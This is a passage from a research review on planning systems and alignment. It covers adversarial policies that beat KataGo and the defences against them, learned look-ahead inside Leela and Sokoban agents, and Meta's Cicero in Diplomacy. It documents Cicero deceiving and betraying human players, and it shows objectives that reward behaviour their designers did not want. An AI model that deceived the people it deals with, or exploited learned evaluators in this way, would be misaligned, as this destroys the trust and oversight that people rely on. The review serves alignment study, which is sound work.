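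*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) proposes a way around this. It extends DreamerV3, an agent that trains a policy inside a learned world model, with a component that predicts a few named properties of the state, such as the agent's coordinates. A hand-written function computes the reward from those properties alone, so engineers can replace the function without retraining the model.

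The model was trained with a goal in one room of a four-room world, and the goal was then moved to the opposite room. It was also trained to push boxes to one set of targets in Sokoban, and the targets were then changed. With the new reward function and a tree search of 256 expansions per step, the model succeeded in 75.6% of attempts on the test tasks, compared with 79.3% for the same search with a perfect simulator. The model was therefore nearly as good as the simulator for this search, and most of the failures came from the search itself, which had no prior or value function for the new goal. In the larger of the two gridworlds, the search always reached nearby goals but reached the most distant one in only 22% of attempts.

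Ordinary DreamerV3 did much worse. Tamassia and colleagues relabelled its old recordings with the new rewards and trained a new reward predictor and policy on them, but DreamerV3 failed on all five test tasks. When they also retrained the world model, it succeeded on one task, in the smallest gridworld. The comparison is a little unfair because DreamerV3 had already failed to master two of the five original tasks, including Sokoban.

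The method still relies on training to connect the named properties to the real world. People have to choose the properties in advance and, for reliable transfer, label them in the training data. If the network confuses two locations, a correctly written rule will reward the agent for going to the wrong one. People also can't write a rule about anything that isn't on the list, such as the vase.

Another approach is to train on many goals from the start. Different world models can produce identical values for one goal, but *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) argues that accurate values for a rich enough set of goals are consistent with only one model. In the parcel example, the model would have had to represent the vase if some training goals had involved it.

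### Planners since MuZero

*VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) combines training on many goals with a value-based model. The model learns from recordings to predict how far each state is from a goal, using any later state in the same recording as the goal. People can then give it a new goal without retraining it. On four datasets, a model trained to predict the next hidden state had far smaller prediction errors than the value-based model but succeeded no more often. In one case its success rate fell from 79.2% to zero because the encoder had learned a trivial representation, which other methods take special steps to prevent.

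They also repeated the test of free search on a larger scale, with 30 datasets of simulated movement and manipulation. The learned policy succeeded 28.0% of the time with no search. When the cross-entropy method searched freely over actions, success fell to 10.0%. When the search considered only actions that the learned policy could generate, success was 52.1%, nearly double the rate with no search.

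Work on TD-MPC2, the control system from the opening section, has taken a similar approach. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) traces persistent overestimates in TD-MPC2's value function to a mismatch between the planner, which collects the data, and the learned policy, which the value function evaluates. The planner then amplifies these errors. The paper's remedy is to keep the learned policy close to the planner's recorded actions, and *Beyond Policy Alignment* builds on the same constraint.

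Learned value functions can also underestimate a stronger policy. *Dream-MPC* (2026) tested a TD-MPC2 value function trained without a planner on the actions of a much stronger policy. The function rated them far too low and gave nearly the same value to every episode, much as He and colleagues' early models misjudged later policies. The errors were much smaller when a planner had collected the training data, so planning during training can widen the region where the learned parts are reliable.

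One recent result supports planning when the objective changes. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) describes a robot system that learns its reward from demonstrations while it practises. While the reward was still changing, the planner succeeded about 30 percentage points more often than the policy alone. A planner can use a new reward immediately, whereas a policy has to catch up through training. After the reward settled, the policy did better than the planner.

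*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which learns a world model from videos and actions before adding a policy and a reward model. The first stage used 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft, with no rewards, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey since updated to cover Dreamer 4. Training this way encourages the model to represent whatever appears on the screen, whether or not a later reward depends on it. The model is still likely to be most accurate about the things players usually do. Although the world model is less dependent on the reward, the goal is no easier to inspect, because Dreamer 4 acts through a policy trained inside the model with learned reward functions.

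## Go and chess engines: exact rules, learned judgement

MuZero learns its model, value function and policy prior through training, so it can be hard to tell which of them caused a bad move. Bad moves by AlphaZero-type engines have fewer possible causes. Programmers give these engines the exact rules of the game, so their search always predicts correctly which position follows a move. Their objective is to win, which is exactly what their users want. They learn only their judgement, which consists of a value function and a policy prior.

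KataGo is an engine of this type for Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board. KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its developers measure its search in visits, which are much like MuZero's simulations. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than the best human players.

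### Training an opponent to find the errors

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary program solely to beat KataGo. It played only against frozen copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search was similar to KataGo's, except that on KataGo's turns it looked up what KataGo's policy network would play. The researchers could run that network on any position but didn't read or alter its weights. The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as its win rate rose.

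The first adversary beat KataGo, playing without search, in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and under the computer scoring rules that KataGo used, its territory didn't count if a few adversary stones were left inside. Human players would normally agree that those stones were dead and remove them. The researchers responded with a hand-written rule that let KataGo pass only when all its legal moves were inside territory it was certain to keep. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

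People could write that rule because they can state exactly when it is safe to pass. The next adversary, trained against the repaired KataGo, found a weakness with no simple repair. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. This cyclic attack won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, although the adversary otherwise plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

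When KataGo loses this way, its value function estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

### Why exact rules don't save the search

KataGo's search applies the rule of capture perfectly, but it looks only a limited number of moves ahead before it relies on the value function. If the value function rates the ring as safe in every position the search reaches, nothing in the search favours moves that protect it. More visits help only if they take the search to the capture itself, or to a position close enough to it for the value estimate to be right.

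That can take a lot of search, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move. With three plausible moves per turn, raising the budget from 4,096 visits to ten million would deepen an exhaustive search by only about seven moves. KataGo's search is more selective and goes deeper on the most promising moves, but its learned parts determine which moves count as promising.

In tests by Wang and colleagues, the adversary's win rate fell from 97% when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move to 82% at one million and 72% at ten million, with 50 games at each of the two larger budgets. At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. Wang and colleagues conclude that search makes an engine more robust but won't make it fully robust by itself. The adversary gained nothing from searching more than 600 visits per move, which suggests that it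 doesn't win by looking further ahead than KataGo.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began adversarial training, starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after more training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

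In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) extended this work to later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. The table combines both groups' results for cyclic attacks, with KataGo's visits per move in brackets.

| Version of KataGo | Adversary's win rate, less search | Adversary's win rate, more search |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | 97% (4,096) | 72% (10 million) |
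| May 2023, adversarial training | 47% (4,096) | 17.5% (100,000) |
| December 2023, adversarial training | 65% (4,096) | 27% (65,536) |
| May 2024, adversarial training | 75% (4,096) | 56% (65,536) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% (4,096) | 42% (65,536) |

Each row is for a different adversary, so the rise between December 2023 and May 2024 doesn't show that KataGo became easier to beat in general. The May adversary also did somewhat better than its predecessor against the December version of KataGo, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits.

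The December version was also vulnerable to what Tseng and colleagues named the gift attack. Go forbids any move that recreates an earlier position. The adversary sets up a situation in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture, because recapturing would repeat a position. This brings one of the adversary's dead groups back to life. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, enough search for KataGo to be superhuman, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more. KataGo's search applies the repetition rule exactly, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids, but the network still misjudged the rule's consequences.

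KataGo's developer added positions from both December attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary in the table's fourth row with 9% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Their own first defence automated this exchange. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained against more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it usually beat all the earlier ones too. The ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions won 81% at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.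 Training it took less than 5% of the computation used for the defence. The defence also seems to have made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The undefended 2022 version beat the final defended one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

For the other defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine from scratch with a transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo uses. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. At 65,536 visits, the transformer engine lost 78% of games to a cyclic adversary trained against it. The original adversary, which had not been trained against a transformer, still won 2.5% of games against the engine at 512 visits. The convolutional design therefore can't be the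 whole cause.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness. An engine that plays only against itself may explore few unusual positions and so never learn to judge them. A similar problem appears in MuZero, whose learned model He and colleagues found to be accurate about its own policy but much less accurate about others. But a lack of examples can't fully explain why KataGo kept failing after many training games with rings in them. To a person, the later cyclic attacks look like small variations on the first, and all of them can be countered by capturing the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. KataGo apparently learned to handle the particular shapes in its training data without learning this general reply.

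To judge whether search is an adequate remedy, Tseng and colleagues compared how quickly KataGo's results improve with more search against an adversary and against a copy of KataGo with a fixed search budget. KataGo needed more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat the copy, even though the copy is a much better Go player. Still, more search reduced the adversary's win rate in every row of the table. On the robot-control task Wall, by contrast, more search made plans worse, partly because the planner searched a faulty world model. A search with exact rules eventually reaches real captures and wins, which can correct a bad estimate.

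### Whether this counts as misalignment

Losing the ring is a capability failure in unfamiliar positions, by the definitions in the opening section. KataGo's goal was specified correctly, and KataGo was still pursuing that goal, since it kept playing the moves that its search rated most likely to win.

KataGo's losses differ from ordinary incompetence because the adversary steers the game towards positions that KataGo misjudges, so an error that rarely matters in normal play decides most of the games. Model exploitation works similarly, except that the planner's own search finds the errors. KataGo's failure is therefore relevant to any design in which a learned judge evaluates plans from a capable source, even if the judge's instructions are perfect.

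These results may not generalize to most tasks, which have no opponent who gains from every mistake and can play unlimited practice games against a frozen copy of the system. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any attack that doesn't adapt took little compute, and they suggest that an engine that kept learning during an attack might be harder to beat. But they also conclude, which seems fair, that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended settings, given how hard it is to achieve in a game with fixed rules, even for engines this far above human level.

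Under the test proposed in the opening section, the alignment problem has shrunk if the remaining failures are mistakes that go away as predictions improve. KataGo is hard to judge by this test because training removed each particular failure, but a new adversary then found another.

The written parts of these systems were much easier to repair than the learned ones. The cyclic weakness, which lies in a learned estimate, survived well over a year of adversarial training, whereas changing one number twice fixed a loophole in a written objective. While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was dragging games out to the 900-move limit, where the training program scored the board as it stood. An adversary could benefit by stalling in a position that it would lose if play continued. The researchers first counted such games as losses, which cut their share from 59% to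 22%, and then penalized them more than ordinary losses, which cut it to zero.

### Look-ahead inside Leela's policy network

So far the planning has taken place in the search, where people can inspect it. A hand-written search would be less of a safeguard if the learned parts also planned. The best evidence of learned planning inside a planning system concerns a policy prior, though some critics worry about a planner hidden in the world model.

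Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Like KataGo, it combines a tree search with learned policy and value networks. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network without the search, so that it picked each move in a single pass. The study used 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network didn't. Each puzzle has one winning line of at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply as the second.

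Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers replaced the activations for one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. Replacing them for the square where the third move would land had an unusually large effect. In one layer, it reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. The largest effect from squares not otherwise involved was less than a third as large, measured in log odds.

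They also found a part of the network that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, deleting that one connection, a single number out of about 1.5 million of its kind, lowered the probability of the correct move by at least the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 18%. A simple classifier given the network's activations predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when given those of an untrained network.

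Leela's network therefore takes account of moves it has not yet played. Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares alternatives, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later found evidence that the network considers more than one line and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. The network probably learns to look ahead because it is trained to predict which moves a tree search will favour, and looking ahead should help it do that.

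None of this is evidence of a goal other than winning. But if engineers changed the objective, Leela's prior, like MuZero's, would still reflect the old one and might still look ahead for winning moves.

### When the network finds the move and drops it

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that Leela's policy network would choose after each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the right move but the final output didn't. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and a classifier could predict the third move with up to 79% accuracy. But the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and 87% of these puzzles require a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network, it solved 72% of the puzzles.

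They also checked whether the training target was wrong by running the search that generates Leela's training data on each puzzle. On average, the search gave 93% of its visits to the right move, so the target was correct. The policy network had instead learned to favour cautious moves, which presumably helps it in ordinary games. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's value network rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the policy network chose. The actor and critic in CoinRun were similarly inconsistent with each other, although both were wrong.

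With enough search, the full engine finds the dropped moves, because the exact rules and a sound value function outweigh the bad prior. It needs more search than it would if its prior came from the second-to-last layer. KataGo's errors with rings are harder to correct because its value function is wrong about them too. A planner with exact rules can therefore recover fairly well from a mistaken prior, but it depends much more on its value function.

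The tendency towards safe moves is a bias in the policy. Sandmann and colleagues report no sign that the network plans towards safety as an end in itself. But their results limit what an auditor can conclude from finding a planning mechanism inside a network, because other parts of the network can override it.

### A planner that nobody wrote

The clearest cases of learned planning come from agents with no hand-written search. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. They trained simple classifiers on the agent's activations to predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions map the agent's plan. In the examples the researchers examined, the plan grew forward from the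 boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent changed it when a route turned out to be blocked. The plans became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving.

To show that the agent uses these plans, they built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the agent's activations to mark the long route as the plan. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random changes of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

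In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar agent's plan predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and training rewards this. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism. Some of the network's weights encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model. These weights extend a path one square at a time. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, so another route can replace it.

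The 2025 study describes the agent as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. It also reports a small difference between the agent's internal score and the reward it trained on. Each step in the game reduces the reward by 0.1 points, but the strength of a planned path doesn't reflect its length. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target first, and the researchers used this to make it take a longer one.

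Of these studies, this one comes closest to finding a separate goal. The agent still tries to get the boxes onto the targets, and Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign. But the study shows how an internal score can leave out part of the reward without anyone noticing during training, because another part of the network compensates. The agent was a model-free policy, so the study doesn't show that such a planner would form inside a system that already has a hand-written search.

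### Why a capable policy contains a world model

A theorem suggests that learned knowledge of this kind will be common. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive a goal as an input, such as "reach this state, then take that action, then reach another state". The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can query the agent's policy can work out the probability *P* of each result of each action, with an error of at most

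$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

In the proof, an examiner offers the agent choices between two goals and infers what the agent knows from its choices. Suppose a robot presses a button that sometimes opens a door. The examiner lets it choose between "in 100 presses, the door opens at most 20 times" and "it opens more than 20 times", then repeats the question with 21, 22 and so on. If the door opens 30% of the time, a competent robot will switch from the second goal to the first at about 30, so the examiner learns the probability from the robot's choices alone.

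With a δ of 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the error for an event with a probability of 0.5 is at most about 0.075. For an event with a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so an agent can meet the theorem's standard without knowing that a rare event can happen. The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate results, and a second theorem shows that even a perfect agent of that kind need not reveal anything about how the world works.

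The original result requires a deterministic agent that can see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements and shows that less general agents must also contain a world model. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) objects to a different assumption, that the agent is competent everywhere. Real agents do well on some tasks and badly on others, and the gap may go unnoticed until a long plan depends on a rare step. KataGo has such a gap in how it judges positions with rings, though not in its knowledge of the rules.

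The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the engines and puzzle agents in this section. It assumes an agent with many goals, while KataGo and Leela each have only one. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true in Sokoban because a box pushed into a corner can't be moved out. More importantly, the theorem shows only that a policy contains information about the world. Finding out whether a network uses that information to plan takes experiments like those on Leela and the Sokoban agents.

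For explicit planners, the result implies that a policy prior good enough to serve many long-term goals would contain a second world model. Nobody wrote this second model, and it might make different predictions from the one the planner uses. The result gives no reason to expect a second goal, because the theorem takes the goal as an input. Richens and colleagues contrast their method with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method infers the world model from a policy and its goals, so an auditor couldn't use it alone to discover a goal that nobody had specified.

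## Cicero: a planner directing a language model in Diplomacy

Unlike the games KataGo and Leela play, Diplomacy involves negotiation. It is a board game about the European powers before the First World War, in which seven players compete for 34 regions called supply centres and rarely make progress without help from one another. Before each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs. They then all submit their orders simultaneously, and are not bound by any agreement they made.

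*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) presented Cicero, a program from Meta that negotiates in ordinary English. It is an early example of an explicit planner directing a language model, an arrangement developed further in later language-model agents with search. KataGo could learn by playing only against itself, but the Meta team had found that a Diplomacy program trained this way played badly with people, because it learned habits that human allies didn't share. So Cicero also learned from 125,261 games between people on a website, about 40,000 of which included the players' messages.

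### From conversation to orders

Cicero goes through the following loop each time it sends or receives a message:

1. Predict the other players' moves. An imitation model, trained on the human games, estimates how likely each move is, given the board and the conversation. The planner then adjusts these estimates by assuming that the players also want a good score.
2. Choose Cicero's own moves for the turn.
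3. Turn the plan into intents, which are sets of orders for Cicero and for the player it is writing to. Cicero's orders are the ones it currently plans to give. For the recipient, the planner picks the plausible move that would help Cicero most.
4. Generate a message. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes it to fit the intents.
5. Filter out messages that are nonsensical, contradict the plan or give too much away.

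When the turn ends, Cicero plays its latest plan.

In the first step, the planner assumes that each player *i* chooses a policy π_i that maximizes

$$u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where *u* is the player's expected share of the final score, π₋ᵢ is what everyone else does, and τ is the imitation model's prediction. The last term measures how far the policy departs from that prediction. A large λ gives human-like play, and a small one gives shrewder play. Since nobody knows how shrewd an opponent is, the planner uses a range of values, from about 0.001 to 0.3.

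Cicero's own move is the one that maximizes

$$u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i}) + \lambda \log \tau_i(a_i),$$

with λ at only 0.003. The conversation therefore counts for more in predicting other players than in choosing Cicero's own moves. The planner looks one turn ahead, works out the new board from the rules, and relies on a value function for everything after that.

| Part of Cicero | Where it came from |
|---|---|
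| Rules of the game, scoring rule, search procedure | Hand-written |
| Value function | Learned from self-play without messages |
| Imitation model of human moves | Learned from human games |
| Language model | Learned from internet text and human players' messages |
| Intents for the current turn | Chosen by the planner |
| Intents for later turns | Generated by a model that imitates people |
| Filters | 16 learned classifiers, other checks using learned models, and hand-written rules |

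To train the language model, the researchers had to label millions of human messages with intents. They couldn't use the orders that players later gave, because some players were lying. If a player promised support and then attacked, labelling the message with the attack would teach the model to promise support when planning an attack. A separate model therefore labelled each message with the orders it seemed to announce. The researchers trained this model on data that excluded the 5% of turns that looked most deceptive.

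In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw only the conversation. One filter then removed messages that made Cicero's planned move seem less likely. On a small test set, the filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 league games against 82 people, who didn't know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8%, while theirs was 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Planning clearly contributed to these results. In simulated games, where an equal share would be 14.3%, Cicero averaged 32% against six programs that only imitated human players, while one such program averaged 4.5% against six Ciceros.

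### The dispute over Cicero's honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, a member of the team, went further on Twitter, writing that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. According to *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Lewis explained that Cicero's messages matched its plans when it sent them, but that it sometimes "changes its mind".

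In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) disagreed after looking through the game logs. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea at England's expense. It then offered to support England there, and England accepted. Cicero's next message to Germany, quoted by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, was "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him." Cicero won the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

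Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of plan can't explain it, because Cicero approached England only after arranging the attack with Germany. They also found that Cicero broke promises. It agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then quickly proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia.

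Meta replied that "the models our researchers built are trained solely to play the game Diplomacy," according to a Futurism story that the blog Prophecy Update (2024) reposted. This addresses the worry that Cicero might deceive people outside the game, but not whether "largely honest" was an accurate description.

### How often Cicero broke its word

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured honesty in 24 new games between people and copies of Cicero. The human players knew a program was taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games.

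The researchers' software compared the moves players committed to in messages against the orders they then gave. It also counted persuasion as successful if the recipient made a suggested move they hadn't already planned.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |
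| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word less often than people did. Yet the human players suspected 14.4% of its messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of one another's.

The rates are rough, because only about half of the messages the software flagged broke a commitment, and it missed 29% of the messages that did break one. It also checked only specific moves, so it could miss a player who agreed to an alliance and then betrayed it. Cicero's design ties its messages most closely to its moves in the current turn, so the software tested the kind of promise Cicero was most likely to keep. The result therefore doesn't contradict the examples of betrayal from the game logs.

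Cicero's strength seems to come mainly from tactics, though repeated deception may have helped it win the North Sea game, as Park and colleagues believe. In 180 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran between copies of Cicero, the most useful form of messaging gained a player about 0.2 supply centres, which could be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous". Messages may matter more against people, though, since copies of Cicero respond little to what others say.

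### What the objective left out

Cicero's planner maximized expected score, plus a small bonus for moves that a person would likely make after the same conversation. This objective did not directly reward keeping a promise. The bonus came closest, because people often do what they have just said they will do.

Suppose Cicero has promised to leave a region empty, and the imitation model assigns keeping the promise 50 times the probability of attacking. Keeping it earns a bonus of 0.003 × ln 50, or about 1.2 percentage points of the final score. If attacking would raise Cicero's expected share from 20% to 22%, Cicero attacks. The promise may have matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, and a later message from another player may have changed the plan.

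Promises about later turns had even less basis in Cicero's planning. The planner chose moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitated people supplied the moves for later turns. A promise of peace next year therefore reflected what people tend to say and do in such positions, rather than a plan to keep the promise.

A player who cares only about winning still has a reason to be honest, since allies who feel cheated may stop cooperating. But Cicero's value function took in the board and recent moves, not the messages. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero didn't model how its dialogue might affect relationships over the course of a game. It may therefore have overestimated how much it would gain by betraying another player. If so, the fault lies partly in a learned estimate, not only in the written objective.

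When its plan changed, Cicero could at least have warned the ally. *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that giving such a warning is part of what separates an acceptable change of mind from deception. But one of Cicero's filters worked against these warnings. When the eight candidate messages differed enough in their expected effect on Cicero's score, the filter discarded the three worst. The researchers added the filter to stop Cicero from revealing its plans to enemies, but a warning to an ally would often score badly too, because the ally would prepare a defence.

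### Errors by the language model

Some of Cicero's false statements were unrelated to its objective. After a ten-minute outage, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Intents contain only orders, so the planner couldn't check a claim about anything else. The researchers relied on a list of roughly 100 blocked words and phrases to catch such inventions.

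The failure in the North Sea game is harder to explain. Cicero's plan may have switched to supporting England and then back. Alternatively, the language model may have written a friendly message that contradicted a hostile plan. Bakhtin and colleagues report that hostile plans sometimes took the language model out of distribution, because people who are about to attack seldom say so. A delay could also have contributed, because in fast games Cicero used a separate machine to write to each player, and news from one player didn't interrupt a message to another. A record of Cicero's intents at each message would help settle the question.

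Whatever the cause, the planner could benefit from England's false belief. It predicted England's moves from the conversation England had seen, which didn't include the deal with Germany, and chose the best response. Nothing in the published design searches for a series of messages that would mislead someone, so "premeditated" probably overstates what happened inside the program. But Park and colleagues define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. The North Sea messages fit that definition much better than they fit the description "largely honest".

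### Lying within the rules

Diplomacy players expect some deceit. In the 24 games, people marked 318 of their own 7,395 messages as lies. *We need to talk about Cicero* calls lying in such a game "at worst banal" and criticizes the lying less than the developers' attempts to explain it away. Someone who wanted only to win would have little reason to complain about Cicero's betrayals.

But Meta's team also wanted an honest player, and they didn't make honesty part of the score. The failure is closer to reward hacking than to goal misgeneralization, because Cicero pursued the objective it was given, which left out something its designers wanted. Wang's robot failed for the same reason when it collided with obstacles, because its objective included only the distance to the goal. More search wouldn't fix this, and a stronger planner would probably find more situations in which breaking a promise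 raises its score.

The developers could have added a penalty for broken promises. This looks feasible for promises about the current turn, because Cicero's intents already record the orders behind each message, and a hand-written rule could penalize any later departure from them. Promises about alliances or future years are harder to cover, because the planner would need a learned model to recognize them in ordinary English. Wongkamjan and colleagues built software for a simpler version of this task, and about half of the commitments it flagged as broken were flagged wrongly. A filter that favours high-scoring messages might start to favour promises too vague for such a model to recognize.

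*Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses Cicero's value model to detect proposals from other players that are likely to be deceptive. Developers could try a similar check on Cicero's own offers, estimating how much an ally would lose by trusting an offer that Cicero then failed to honor.

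## Language-model agents with external search

In Cicero, the language model wrote messages while a separate planner chose the moves. In many later systems, the language model also does part of the planning. It may propose actions, predict their results, score them, translate a request into a formal goal, or write the world model as a program. A hand-written search or checker still runs outside the model, but the protection this gives depends on which of these tasks the model does.

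### One small task, three designs

Suppose a household robot faces three boxes. Box A is on box B, and box C, which holds a cake, stands alone. The owner asks the robot to free box B but doesn't think to mention the cake. The robot could put A on the floor or on C. Either move frees B, but putting A on C crushes the cake.

Some designs leave only the search algorithm outside the language model. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) introduced one called RAP, in which the model proposes actions and predicts the state that would follow each, while Monte Carlo tree search decides which sequence to extend. For the boxes, the model would propose both moves, describe the result of each and score it. A survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), points out that the score comes from the same model. It combines two quantities:

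$$r = r_1^{\alpha}\, r_2^{1-\alpha}$$

One term in RAP's objective reflects how likely the model was to propose the action, and the other reflects how far the action seems to advance the task. A policy prior is therefore part of the objective as well as a guide to the search. Whether the robot spares the cake depends on whether the model's scores account for the cake. They may well do so without anyone writing a rule, since language models have learned a lot about cakes.

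WebDreamer applies this idea to websites. The model predicts what a click would do before the agent makes it, which is useful because an agent can't take back a purchase. According to *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024), WebDreamer did substantially better on three benchmarks than agents that react without looking ahead. It was also competitive with a tree search that tries actions on the site itself, and four to five times as efficient.

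A symbolic planner leaves less for the language model to do. In *LLM+P* (2023), the language model translates the request into a formal planning language, and a conventional planner solves the resulting problem. Here the translation might record that A is on B and that C is clear, with "B is clear" as the goal. Moving A to the floor or onto C reaches that goal in one step, so the planner could return either move unless the translation adds that C must stay clear. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), the language model proposes whole plans, and external checkers accept or reject them.

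The language model can also write the world model as ordinary program code. For the boxes, it would write functions that list the legal moves, work out the result of each and assign a reward, and a standard search algorithm would call them. If the program doesn't account for crushed cakes, the search may well choose a plan that crushes one. But a person can read the program beforehand and notice what is missing.

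### When more search lowers accuracy

In RAP, the model scores its own output. Engineers often instead train a separate verifier, a network that estimates whether an answer, or one step of it, is correct. The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N sampling, where the language model writes N answers and the system submits the highest-scoring one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) notes that most tree-search methods treat such a score as if it were exactly the reward people care about.

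*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested best-of-N with a small Llama model and a learned reward model as the verifier. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 answers per problem. On BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The highest reward score can only rise as more answers are sampled, so this is the pattern Tian and colleagues found in robot planning, where predicted cost improved while real success fell.

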